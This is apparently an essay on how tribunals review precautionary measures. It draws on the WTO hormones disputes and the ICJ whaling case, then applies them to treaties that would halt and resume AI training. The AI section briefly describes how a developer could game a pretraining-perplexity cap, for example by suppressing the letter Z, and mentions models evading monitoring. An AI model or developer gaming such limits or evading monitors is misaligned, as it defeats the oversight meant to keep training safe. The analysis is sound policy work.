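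The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2008. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to a paradigm shift, meaning a rare and radical change in understanding. Neither small advances nor the mere possibility of more research makes earlier evidence insufficient. But a government does not have to wait for a paradigm shift and may act when new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment.

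All sides accepted that evidence could become insufficient in this way. The United States suggested this might happen if scientists discovered a new pathway for a risk. Canada gave the examples of new sources of exposure and signs of harm at lower doses. In each case, the earlier studies could be sound but not answer the new question.

The judges also corrected the panel's use of JECFA's work. An international assessment is evidence that the science is sufficient, but a government can rebut that evidence. A government that wants more protection than the international standard provides may also need research that the international body did not do. The judges therefore rejected the panel's view that a government's chosen level of protection is irrelevant to whether the evidence is sufficient.

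A government that accepts no risk could abuse this by always asking for another study. The judges tried to prevent that by insisting that the decision remain "a rigorous and objective process", whatever level of protection the government has chosen. A panel can therefore reject endless demands for research, but it has little guidance on when to do so.

### What a more sensitive test revealed about children

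The judges used the evidence on children to show how the panel's threshold had affected its findings. A 1994 study by Klein and colleagues had measured oestradiol, a natural sex hormone, with a method 100 times more sensitive than the usual one, and found much lower levels in children before puberty than earlier measurements had shown.

This matters because the amount of hormone in meat has to be compared with what the body already produces. Suppose, with invented figures, that treated beef adds 1 nanogram a day. That is 1 per cent of what a child's body makes if it makes 100 nanograms a day, but 10 per cent if it makes only 10. A safety limit that assumed 100 might be too generous if the true figure were 10.

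The panel had dismissed the study because other scientists had not validated its method and because it measured oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban. But Dr Sippell, one of the panel's experts, called the new methods a "quantum leap" and thought the available data were insufficient. Dr De Brabander said he could not call JECFA's data bad, but that nobody knew whether they were good. Even Alan Boobis, who doubted Klein's figures, accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than scientists had thought.

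The WTO Appellate Body did not decide whether Klein was right. It said the panel should have looked further into whether the findings mattered for the other hormones, because the European scientists had cited uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels as a reason for setting no safe threshold for any of the six.

### Why the hormones appeal ended without an answer

The Appellate Body did not go on to apply the correct test to the provisional ban. It said the panel's analysis had too many flaws and the two sides disagreed too strongly about the facts.

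The panel had asked whether new evidence overturned the fundamentals, so it had made no findings on whether the evidence still allowed an objective assessment. In its findings on each of the five hormones, it had also relied on Boobis or Jacques Boisseau, whose appointments the judges found unfair. The judges recommended that the governments start a new proceeding to decide whether the revised ban complied.

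### How far precaution can excuse a breach

Governments defending these measures often also relied on the precautionary principle. A well-known version comes from the declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

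In the first hormones appeal, the European Communities argued that the precautionary principle was a rule of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, or at least a general principle of law. The Appellate Body thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to decide. It found the principle reflected in Article 5.7, in the agreement's preamble and in the right to seek more protection than international standards provide. It also said panels should remember that responsible governments tend to act cautiously when people could suffer irreversible harm, such as death. But the agreement does not make the principle an excuse for breaching its terms, and the principle does not change how panels interpret the treaty's words.

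Later tribunals kept to this position. When Japan argued in 1999 that the duty to have sufficient evidence should be read in light of the precautionary principle, the WTO Appellate Body repeated what it had said in the hormones case. In EC–Biotech, the European Communities argued that the principle had by then become a general principle of international law. The WTO panel replied that no international court had yet recognised it as one in an authoritative decision, and declined to do so itself.

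Prevost (2005) concluded that the rulings had confined precaution in the SPS Agreement almost entirely to Article 5.7, where the conditions were rigorous but realistic. That seems right for the cases up to then. The 2008 ruling gave precaution somewhat more weight, because the judges said the four conditions in Article 5.7 should be interpreted with precaution in mind.

Two recent opinions on climate change treat precaution as part of a state's duty to act. In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the UN's law of the sea convention, advised that states must take all necessary measures to control marine pollution from greenhouse gases. It said that science is crucial in deciding which measures are necessary, but that states must apply the precautionary approach where the science is uncertain. The convention does not mention that approach, but the tribunal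 found it implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which includes potential harm. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated the precautionary approach as a guide to interpreting states' obligations and advised that states should not delay preventing harm because of scientific uncertainty.

Under the SPS Agreement, a tribunal checks whether a government that wants to restrict trade as a precaution has met the conditions for doing so. The climate opinions instead concern governments that might do too little, and they make it harder for those governments to use uncertainty as an excuse. The opinions are advisory, and neither court had to decide whether a particular country's evidence justified a particular restriction. They therefore strengthen the case for acting early without showing how much evidence an early measure needs.

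### When the research stalls

The duties to do research and review the measure could undermine the caution that Article 5.7 is meant to allow. Lang imagines a government that has good reason for a provisional measure but fails to do the research in time. On the Appellate Body's reading, the measure becomes unlawful, even if the danger is still just as plausible. The government must then satisfy Article 5.1, which requires a risk assessment, though there is not yet enough evidence for one.

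Lang would treat research and review as duties separate from the right to adopt a measure. A government that neglected them would breach the treaty and have to carry them out, but its measure would remain lawful. He points out that the article says a government "may" adopt a measure and, in a separate sentence, that it "shall" seek more information. The drafters could have written "provided that" if they had wanted the right to depend on the duty to seek information.

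The United States had answered a similar argument from Japan in 1999 by saying that, without the research condition, a government could keep a provisional measure indefinitely. Lang thinks this concern is overstated, because the government would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient. But a government that does no research helps to keep the evidence insufficient, which makes this requirement easier to meet when it is most needed. Exporters can pay for studies, and often have good reason to, but the government that imposed the measure would then gain from waiting.

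The table compares how the two readings apply to a measure that met the first two conditions when the government adopted it. Some of the entries are predictions because the rulings do not settle every case.

| What happened to the research | Appellate Body's reading | Lang's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The government never started it | Measure unlawful | Measure lawful, but the government must do the research |
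| The government tried, but the results were inconclusive | Measure probably lawful if the government keeps reviewing it | Measure lawful |
| The answer will take decades | Measure probably lawful, since a reasonable period depends on the difficulty | Measure lawful |
| The government could not afford its own studies | Measure probably lawful if it sought information elsewhere | Measure lawful |
| The research now allows a risk assessment | Government must base its measure on an assessment | Government must base its measure on an assessment |

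The two readings differ clearly only when a government has made no real effort to seek information. Under the Appellate Body's reading, a government must seek information but need not find it, and it may keep the measure after a review. A poor country can also ask international organisations for information instead of running its own experiments. The objection is therefore weaker when a government's research has stalled than when the government has not tried.

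The WTO Appellate Body's 2008 ruling could still put pressure on a cautious government, because it described insufficient evidence as a "transitory" state that lasts until the government obtains what it needs. For some questions, that may never happen. Two of the panel's experts said that studies of human populations might never identify which substance had caused a cancer, because people are exposed to so many possible causes. A panel that took "transitory" literally might eventually rule against a government that had done everything it could. The 1999 ruling gives better guidance, because it makes the time allowed depend on how difficult the research is.

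The research condition seems worth keeping. Temporary restrictions easily outlast their reasons, and Japan's testing requirement lasted for decades although the missing experiments were relatively easy. But Lang is right that the penalty can be harsh when the danger is serious, and that it is unclear whether a government can save its measure by doing the research late. A treaty could solve this by giving a government that loses for lack of research a fixed time to do it, and letting the measure stand until then.

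## What happened after the rulings

Neither a WTO panel nor the ICJ can carry out its own rulings, so a government that loses still decides how to respond. The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and accepted higher tariffs on its exports. Japan ended JARPA II as the Court had ordered, started a smaller programme the next year and later left the whaling convention.

### Europe kept the hormone ban

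An arbitrator gave the European Communities until 13 May 1999 to comply with the hormones ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* reports that they had not finished their scientific review by then and decided not to consider lifting the ban without further study. WTO rules let the winning government respond by raising tariffs on the other side's goods, up to the value of the trade it is losing. If the governments disagree about that value, arbitrators set it.

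According to the WTO arbitrators, the United States asked to retaliate against trade worth US$202 million a year. They allowed it US$116.8 million. They allowed Canada C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. From July 1999 the United States charged a 100 per cent duty on a list of European foods that included Roquefort cheese, truffles and Dijon mustard. It left British products off the list because the United Kingdom supported lifting the ban.

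The United States had tried this before the WTO existed. Between 1989 and 1996 it charged the same duty on about US$93 million of European goods a year, and the ban stayed in place then too. The WTO procedure added an independent estimate of the loss and a legal limit on retaliation.

The ceiling helps to explain why retaliation failed. It equals the exporters' estimated loss, so a government that values its ban more than that will keep the ban and accept the duties. The duties also fell on cheese and mustard makers, who had no control over hormone policy, and did nothing for American cattle farmers. In 2000 Congress tried to increase the pressure with a law that required the government to rotate the list of products periodically. The US trade office did not announce a new list until January 2009. The new list would have raised the duty on Roquefort to 300 per cent, but the office postponed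 the change while the two sides negotiated.

Europe paid for 17 studies of the hormones, and its scientific committee issued opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002 supporting the revised ban. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed newer evidence in 2007. It found convincing evidence linking red meat to some hormone-dependent cancers, but said nobody knew whether hormone residues contributed, and it still could not estimate the size of the risk from the new data. The research therefore gave Europe a better record for defending the ban, but did not settle whether the residues were harmful, which the two sides had disputed since the 1980s.

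After the 2008 appeal ended without a ruling on the revised ban, Europe began the new proceeding that the Appellate Body had recommended. The governments held consultations in February 2009 and then settled. USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* gives the date of the agreement as 13 May 2009, ten years to the day after the original deadline. It set out three phases, and these were the terms of the first two:

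1. Europe would admit 20,000 tonnes a year of hormone-free beef without duty, and the United States would keep its extra duties on a shorter list of products.
2. Europe would raise the quota to 45,000 tonnes, and the United States would suspend the remaining duties.

The quota was also open to other countries, and Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of it. In December 2016 the US trade office took steps to bring the duties back. A further agreement in 2019 reserved part of the quota for American beef, starting at 18,500 tonnes a year and rising to 35,000 over seven years, as FreightWaves' *Deal to allow more US beef exports to EU* reported. The trade office expected duty-free exports to grow from US$150 million a year to US$420 million. The expected US$420 million is well above the US$116.8 million loss the arbitrators had estimated, even after two decades of inflation. Canada settled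 separately with Europe in 2011.

The settlement gave farmers a reason to raise some cattle without hormones and spared both governments another ruling on the science. It did not establish that the European ban is lawful, and the Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending.

The latest transatlantic trade deal has not changed the ban. In a joint statement in August 2025, the two sides promised to simplify sanitary certificates. The European Commission called its food safety standards a "clear red line" and refused to negotiate on them, according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025). The EU regulation implementing the deal's tariff terms took effect on 1 July 2026 and runs until the end of 2029. Thomson Reuters' *The EU-US Tariff Framework Takes Effect* (2026) lists new duty-free quotas for 25,000 tonnes of American pork and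 3,000 tonnes of bison, but none for beef.

When European negotiators agreed on the regulation in May 2026, the US trade office said the EU still had to deal with the wider issue of non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). Britain, which opposed the ban in the 1990s, now defends it. Its 2025 deal with the United States gave each side a beef quota of 13,000 tonnes but still excluded meat from hormone-treated cattle, BusinessWorld's *UK farmers welcome no weakening of import standards in US trade deal* reported.

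### Japan's return to the Antarctic

Japan said at once that it would obey the whaling judgment. In the 2014–15 season it sent ships to the Antarctic only to survey whales and killed none. In November 2014 it proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, which aimed to kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years.

The plan corrected several of the faults the Court had found in JARPA II. It dropped fin and humpback whales, set an end date and scheduled a review halfway through. Japan derived the figure of 333 mainly from one calculation of how many whales it needed to detect a change in the age at which they mature.

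In early 2015, an independent expert panel reviewed the plan on behalf of the Scientific Committee. It concluded that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales to achieve the programme's aims, and recommended more work on non-lethal methods first. Japan supplied further analyses, and the Committee then split over whether they were enough. The Whaling Commission had already asked governments in September 2014 to issue no new permits until it had considered the Committee's advice. Japan's fleet sailed in December 2015, before the Commission's next meeting in October 2016.

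The ships killed 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons, 1,332 in all. In the last four seasons of JARPA II, while the case was before the Court, Japan had killed about 790, or just under 200 a year. The judgment stopped the Antarctic hunt for one season and led to a target 61 per cent below JARPA II's 850, but once the hunt resumed, Japan killed more whales each year than in those four seasons.

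This did not breach the order, which covered only JARPA II. Australia might still have argued in a new case that NEWREP-A, like JARPA II, had not adequately studied alternatives to killing whales. But in October 2015, two months before the fleet left, Japan changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, the living resources of the sea. Japan's government said such disputes were better suited to the procedures of the UN's law of the sea convention, which provide for scientific experts, but no tribunal reviewed NEWREP-A.

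A state can usually narrow its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction for future cases, but a WTO member must answer complaints for as long as it belongs to the organisation.

### Japan's withdrawal from the convention

In September 2018 Japan asked the Whaling Commission to allow some commercial whaling and to make the Commission's decisions easier to adopt. The members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. That December Japan announced that it would leave the convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling began the next day.

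Japan now hunts only in its territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Its first annual limit was 383 minke, Bryde's and sei whales. In 2023 its whalers killed 294. In 2024 the government also allowed them to hunt up to 59 fin whales, and they killed 30. Japan was still outside the Commission in 2025, although it attends meetings as an observer.

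Australia had wanted to stop whaling in the Antarctic, and Japan did stop after the 2018–19 season. The judgment probably contributed by making research whaling harder to justify, but low demand for whale meat, the cost of sending a fleet south and the 2018 vote also gave Japan reasons to stop. Japan was one of the few members of the convention that still wanted to hunt whales on a large scale, and once it left, the convention could no longer limit its catches.

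### Why the Commission never lifted the moratorium

Japan's complaint about the Commission goes back to the wording of the 1982 moratorium. The clause, which the International Court of Justice quoted in its judgment, required the review based on scientific advice and the assessment by 1990. It also required the Commission to "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". Whaling countries read this as a promise that the ban would be temporary.

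The Scientific Committee had assessed some stocks by 1990, and it also designed the Revised Management Procedure, a new method for setting catch limits. The method uses only past catches and estimates of whale numbers, including their margin of error. It sets the limit at zero if a stock seems to be below 54 per cent of its size before whaling. Above that level, the allowed catch rises with the size of the stock and falls when the estimates are less certain. If a government goes more than eight years without a new survey, the limit shrinks in stages. The designers tested the method in computer simulations covering a century, using biased surveys and incomplete catch records.

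In 1993 the Committee unanimously recommended the method, but the Commission declined to adopt it. The Committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but decided not to use it until members agreed on a wider scheme for inspecting whaling ships. Talks on that scheme broke down in 2006, and the zero catch limits remain.

Whaling countries say the majority had turned against whaling in principle and used inspection as a pretext. The 1993 vote is their best evidence, because the scientists had done what the Commission asked and were unanimous. Some governments also said openly that they would oppose commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 (it rejoined ten years later), and Norway, which had objected to the moratorium and so was not bound by it, resumed commercial whaling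 in 1993.

Opponents of whaling reply that a safe catch limit is useless if nobody enforces it. They had good reason to worry, because in the early 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had falsified their records for decades. Later research put the unreported catch at nearly 180,000 whales. The inspection talks stalled on substantive questions, such as who would pay for observers, whether to keep DNA records of whale meat and whether the scheme would also restrict research whaling.

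Both accounts are partly right, but the voting rule explains more than either. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so once the limit was zero, just over a quarter of the members could keep it there for any reason. The clause required the Commission to consider a change but did not specify what finding would oblige it to make one, so the scientific work could inform the decision but not force it. If the drafters had instead let the zero limits expire in 1990 unless three-quarters of members renewed them, the same rule would have favored the whaling countries, and the scientific work still could not have forced a decision.

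### How long the disputes took

The table shows the number of calendar months from the formal complaint (at the WTO, a request for consultations) to the final ruling, and from the ruling to a settlement or other resolution. The hormones entries are for the American complaint.

| Dispute | Complaint | Complaint to ruling | Ruling to resolution | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC–Hormones | January 1996 | 2 years | 11 years 4 months | Quota for hormone-free beef; the ban remains |
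| Australia–Salmon | October 1995 | 3 years | 1 year 7 months | Agreement with Canada after a second panel ruled against Australia |
| Japan–Agricultural Products II | April 1997 | 1 year 10 months | 2 years 6 months | Agreement on new quarantine rules |
| Japan–Apples | March 2002 | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 9 months | Agreement after a second panel ruled against Japan |
| EC–Biotech | May 2003 | 3 years 4 months | Unresolved with the United States | Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010 |
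| US/Canada–Continued Suspension | November 2004 | 3 years 11 months | 7 months | The 2009 beef agreement |
| Australia–Apples | August 2007 | 3 years 3 months | 9 months | Australia adopted new import conditions |
| Whaling in the Antarctic | May 2010 | 3 years 10 months | Immediate | Japan ended JARPA II, then started NEWREP-A |
| Korea–Radionuclides | May 2015 | 3 years 11 months | 1 month | Korea corrected how it had published the measures; the restrictions remained |

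Rulings became slower as the scientific records grew. The three earliest complaints took three years or less, while the five filed from 2003 onwards each took at least three years and three months. The disputed measure normally stays in force during the case, and WTO remedies do not compensate exporters for losses during that time. The ICJ can order a state to stop an activity while a case is pending, but Australia did not ask it to do so in the whaling case.

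The quarantine disputes ended fairly quickly, probably because a government can replace one inspection rule with another without much public attention. Measures that many voters care about lasted much longer. In the biotech dispute, the EU was still filing regular progress reports almost 20 years after it lost. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), refers to addendum 206 of the progress report. In June 2026, European governments again failed to reach a clear majority for or against two genetically modified soybeans and one maize (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). The Commission sent the decisions to an appeal committee.

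### The WTO without its appeal tribunal

A government that loses before a WTO panel today can often avoid a binding result. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and since December 2019 it has had too few. The United States has blocked every attempt to appoint more, which it can do alone because the WTO makes these appointments by consensus. Member governments cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the losing government can appeal to the empty Appellate Body and leave the report without legal force. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

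The United States says the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by adding to the obligations that governments had agreed to. USTR argues that limits on the tribunal protect American sovereignty by keeping the country from becoming subject to rules that Congress has not approved. The hormones dispute was one source of friction. Within a month of the 2008 report, the United States circulated a written statement of its concerns (cited in Cho 2009, *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*). The report's four checks on a risk assessment illustrate the complaint, since they do not appear in the SPS Agreement. But the agreement does not say how closely a panel should review a risk assessment, so some tribunal had to decide. Without appeals, each panel can now decide differently.

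The American position also benefits the United States in practice. On 24 February 2026 it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to fill the seven vacancies. At about the same time, it appealed to the empty Appellate Body against a panel's ruling on its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The 100th block came that September (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*), on the 25th according to the list of meetings in USTR's *WTO Remarks and Mentions*.

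Some members set up a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to send appeals to arbitration, as Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules allows. Arbitrators are chosen at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 62 WTO members that account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, the United Kingdom, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico take part, but the United States does not.

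The result of a new food-safety case would therefore depend partly on who brought it. If Canada challenged the European hormone ban again, the loser could appeal to arbitrators and would have to accept their award. If the United States brought the same case, either side could leave it unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. Governments can also agree to delay a decision, as India and Taiwan have repeatedly done with a 2023 panel report on India's technology tariffs, most recently until 27 October 2026, according to Third World Network.

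A panel's ruling can still be effective without an appeal. Mexico won its avocado case against Costa Rica in 2022, and Costa Rica let the WTO adopt the report. Both countries belonged to the interim arrangement, so an appeal would have led to a real hearing.

### Concerns that never reach a panel

Governments take far more complaints about food-safety measures to the SPS Committee, where all WTO members discuss them, than to a panel. One government raises a "specific trade concern" and the government responsible for the measure responds. Other members can support the concern, but the Committee does not rule on it.

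The WTO (2026) reported that members had raised 640 concerns there between 1995 and the November 2026 meeting. Governments described 326 of them as resolved and 75 as partly resolved, together 63 per cent of the total. New concerns at that meeting included Japan's slow approval of beef from Paraguay and Colombia's refusal to recognise Chile as free of bird flu.

Raising a concern in the Committee costs little and lets officials fix a misunderstanding before either side has a legal position to defend. But the Committee's success rate depends on what governments report. In 2026 the WTO's staff asked 39 members about older concerns and 25 replied, so some of the other 239 concerns may have ended without anyone telling the Committee. A concern may also be resolved because the exporter accepted the restriction or found another market, so a resolution does not show that anyone tested the science.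 The most difficult concerns tend to come back. Of the 78 that members raised in November 2026, 73 had been raised before.

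## What a decision to resume AI training would put before a tribunal

As of December 2026, no treaty halts AI training, so no state could bring a dispute about resuming it. Researchers have drafted agreements that would halt it, one company has delayed its next training run, and another has proposed shared limits. All of them are clearer about when training should stop than about how to show that it could safely resume.

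### Draft agreements for a halt

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would prevent, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of what governments could agree to.

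The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector could refuse, and the article on training does not require them to give reasons.

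Under the draft, an international technical body could pause a single training run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the run would stay paused until the body thought it safe to continue. A government that discovered an illegal run would have to stop it, and the run could restart only with the technical body's approval.

Lifting the whole halt is a much larger decision. Scher and colleagues suggest these conditions, though they leave the details open:

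- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved such problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. Each country would have a veto over the technical body, and the council could act only by consensus. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place for any reason. In the Whaling Commission, members with just over a quarter of the votes can keep the moratorium in place.

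In their notes, Scher and colleagues observe that numerical caps prevent disputes about the meaning of qualitative language. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The halt they propose uses a numerical cap, but their conditions for ending it are qualitative. A tribunal could check whether a training run exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations far more easily than whether a consensus was "established".

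*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, commits the parties to a dispute resolution process. The process is meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", the steps that parties may take against a state they believe is endangering everyone, so it is aimed mainly at suspected cheating. A complaint that the technical body had relied on weak evidence when it approved training would be a different kind of dispute and would need its own standard of review.

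Before MIRI drafted its treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, had also proposed banning AI systems that took more than a set amount of computation to develop.

Some advocates of a halt would make resumption depend on politics. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. A tribunal would have little science to review in that decision, because it would rest on a judgment about China's intentions.

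The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel publishes a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and the panel cannot halt training or allow it to resume. A reviewing body could still use the reports as background, much as the ICJ's judges turned to climate scientists from the IPCC.

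### What the companies have proposed

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay in September 2026 calling for slower AI development. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In it, he still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

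According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the model than it had at the time. Anthropic set this standard and will decide for itself when the standard has been met. The passage does not define it, so an outsider could not check the decision to resume against it.

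That arrangement has a weakness. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in that position loses money by waiting too long, but it might also benefit from a general slowdown that preserved its lead.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, thought this amounted to having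 no limits, presumably because the companies could keep moving them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as one measure for setting the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not go below an agreed perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

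In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but named three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149 on a general index of capability, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first.

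Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily evade the limit by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose a model predicts one letter at a time, and its developer trains it to give Z a probability of one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Z makes up roughly one in 1,400 letters of English, so the average loss rises by about 0.16 and the perplexity by about 18 per cent, although the model remains almost as useful.

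The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem because it also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

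Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The risk of gaming matters for a tribunal that reviews reasoning, because a developer with something to hide can also write a coherent safety case. In the whaling case, the judges could at least compare Japan's plan with its calculations and catches.

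### Import bans, whaling permits and resumption decisions

If a treaty had halted AI training, a decision to resume it would be more like a whaling permit than like the European hormone ban, because it would allow something that a general rule forbids.

| | Hormone ban | Whaling permit | Resumption decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | Trade is free | Commercial whaling is prohibited | Large training runs are prohibited |
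| Who decides | The importing government | The whalers' own government | An international technical body |
| Who had to make the first case | The exporting governments | In effect, the government that issued the permit | The treaty would have to specify |
| If the tribunal wrongly upholds the decision | Exporters lose sales | Whales die without good reason | Unsafe training goes ahead |
| If the tribunal wrongly rejects it | People may eat unsafe food | Scientists lose data | The benefits of AI arrive later |

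The comparison suggests that the technical body should have to explain why training can resume, because it would be departing from the treaty's general rule and would have evidence that most governments lacked. Judge Owada's objection in the whaling case would also apply, since a treaty that gives a body the power to decide arguably creates a presumption that the body decides properly. The drafters could settle the point in one sentence by requiring the body to publish its reasons and show that it has met each condition.

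The possible harm from a mistake supports the same conclusion, though not for everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a year's delay. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Scher and colleagues cite experts who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If those experts are right, a year of useful safety research could easily lower the risk by that much. Someone who shares Amodei's worry about authoritarian states might answer that waiting could raise the risk.

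The figure of a thousand is a choice about how much risk to accept, like the appropriate level of protection in a food-safety dispute, so a tribunal cannot get it from science and the parties would need to set it in the treaty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, make a similar choice openly in their scheme for limiting the computation that companies spend on improving AI. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work escape the limit. They also want a definition that is easy to adjudicate and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way.

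A state might instead challenge a refusal to resume. Because the technical body would then be following the general rule, a tribunal could reasonably expect the challenger to show that the conditions had been met. But the challenger would need access to the evidence, and the body should still have to say which condition remained unmet. Otherwise a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone justifying it, as whaling countries say happened with the moratorium.

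### Where the comparison with a permit fails

Japan issued whaling permits to its own nationals, and no international body could block the permits. Only the ICJ could rule on whether the whaling was really for research. In a decision to resume AI training, an international technical body would provide an outside check on national interests, so a tribunal would have a reason to give that body's judgment more weight than the ICJ gave Japan's. That reason is weaker under MIRI's draft, because the two countries with a veto are also home to most leading AI developers.

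The difference also affects whom a state could sue. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so a government could not sue the technical body there. It could sue the country where training was about to restart, but that country would answer that it had followed the body's decision. A treaty would therefore need to create a tribunal that could hear cases against the technical body itself.

An order to stop also achieves less once training is complete. When the ICJ ordered Japan to revoke its permits, the hunt stopped and the remaining whales were safe for that season. A trained AI model would still exist after such an order, as a file that people can copy. Scher and colleagues say the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise also have to control its use. To be useful, a reviewing body would usually have to rule before training began.

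### Evidence that is secret, or that a model can distort

Most evidence about advanced AI models belongs to the companies that build them, whereas any scientist can study the fish and apples at issue in the WTO disputes. Kaplan notes that companies rarely publish data even on pretraining loss. MIRI's draft would give the technical body supervised access to the code and data for runs that need approval, but inspectors could not take data off-site. The body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A third country would be in a worse position than Australia was in the whaling case, because Australia could read Japan's research plan.

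The secrecy is partly justified, because a rival could use the code to build the same model. A reviewing body could send its own experts to examine the material on site and let both sides question them about their findings. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would also help, because they could testify about what they had seen without handing over the files. But a state that distrusted them would have few ways to check their testimony.

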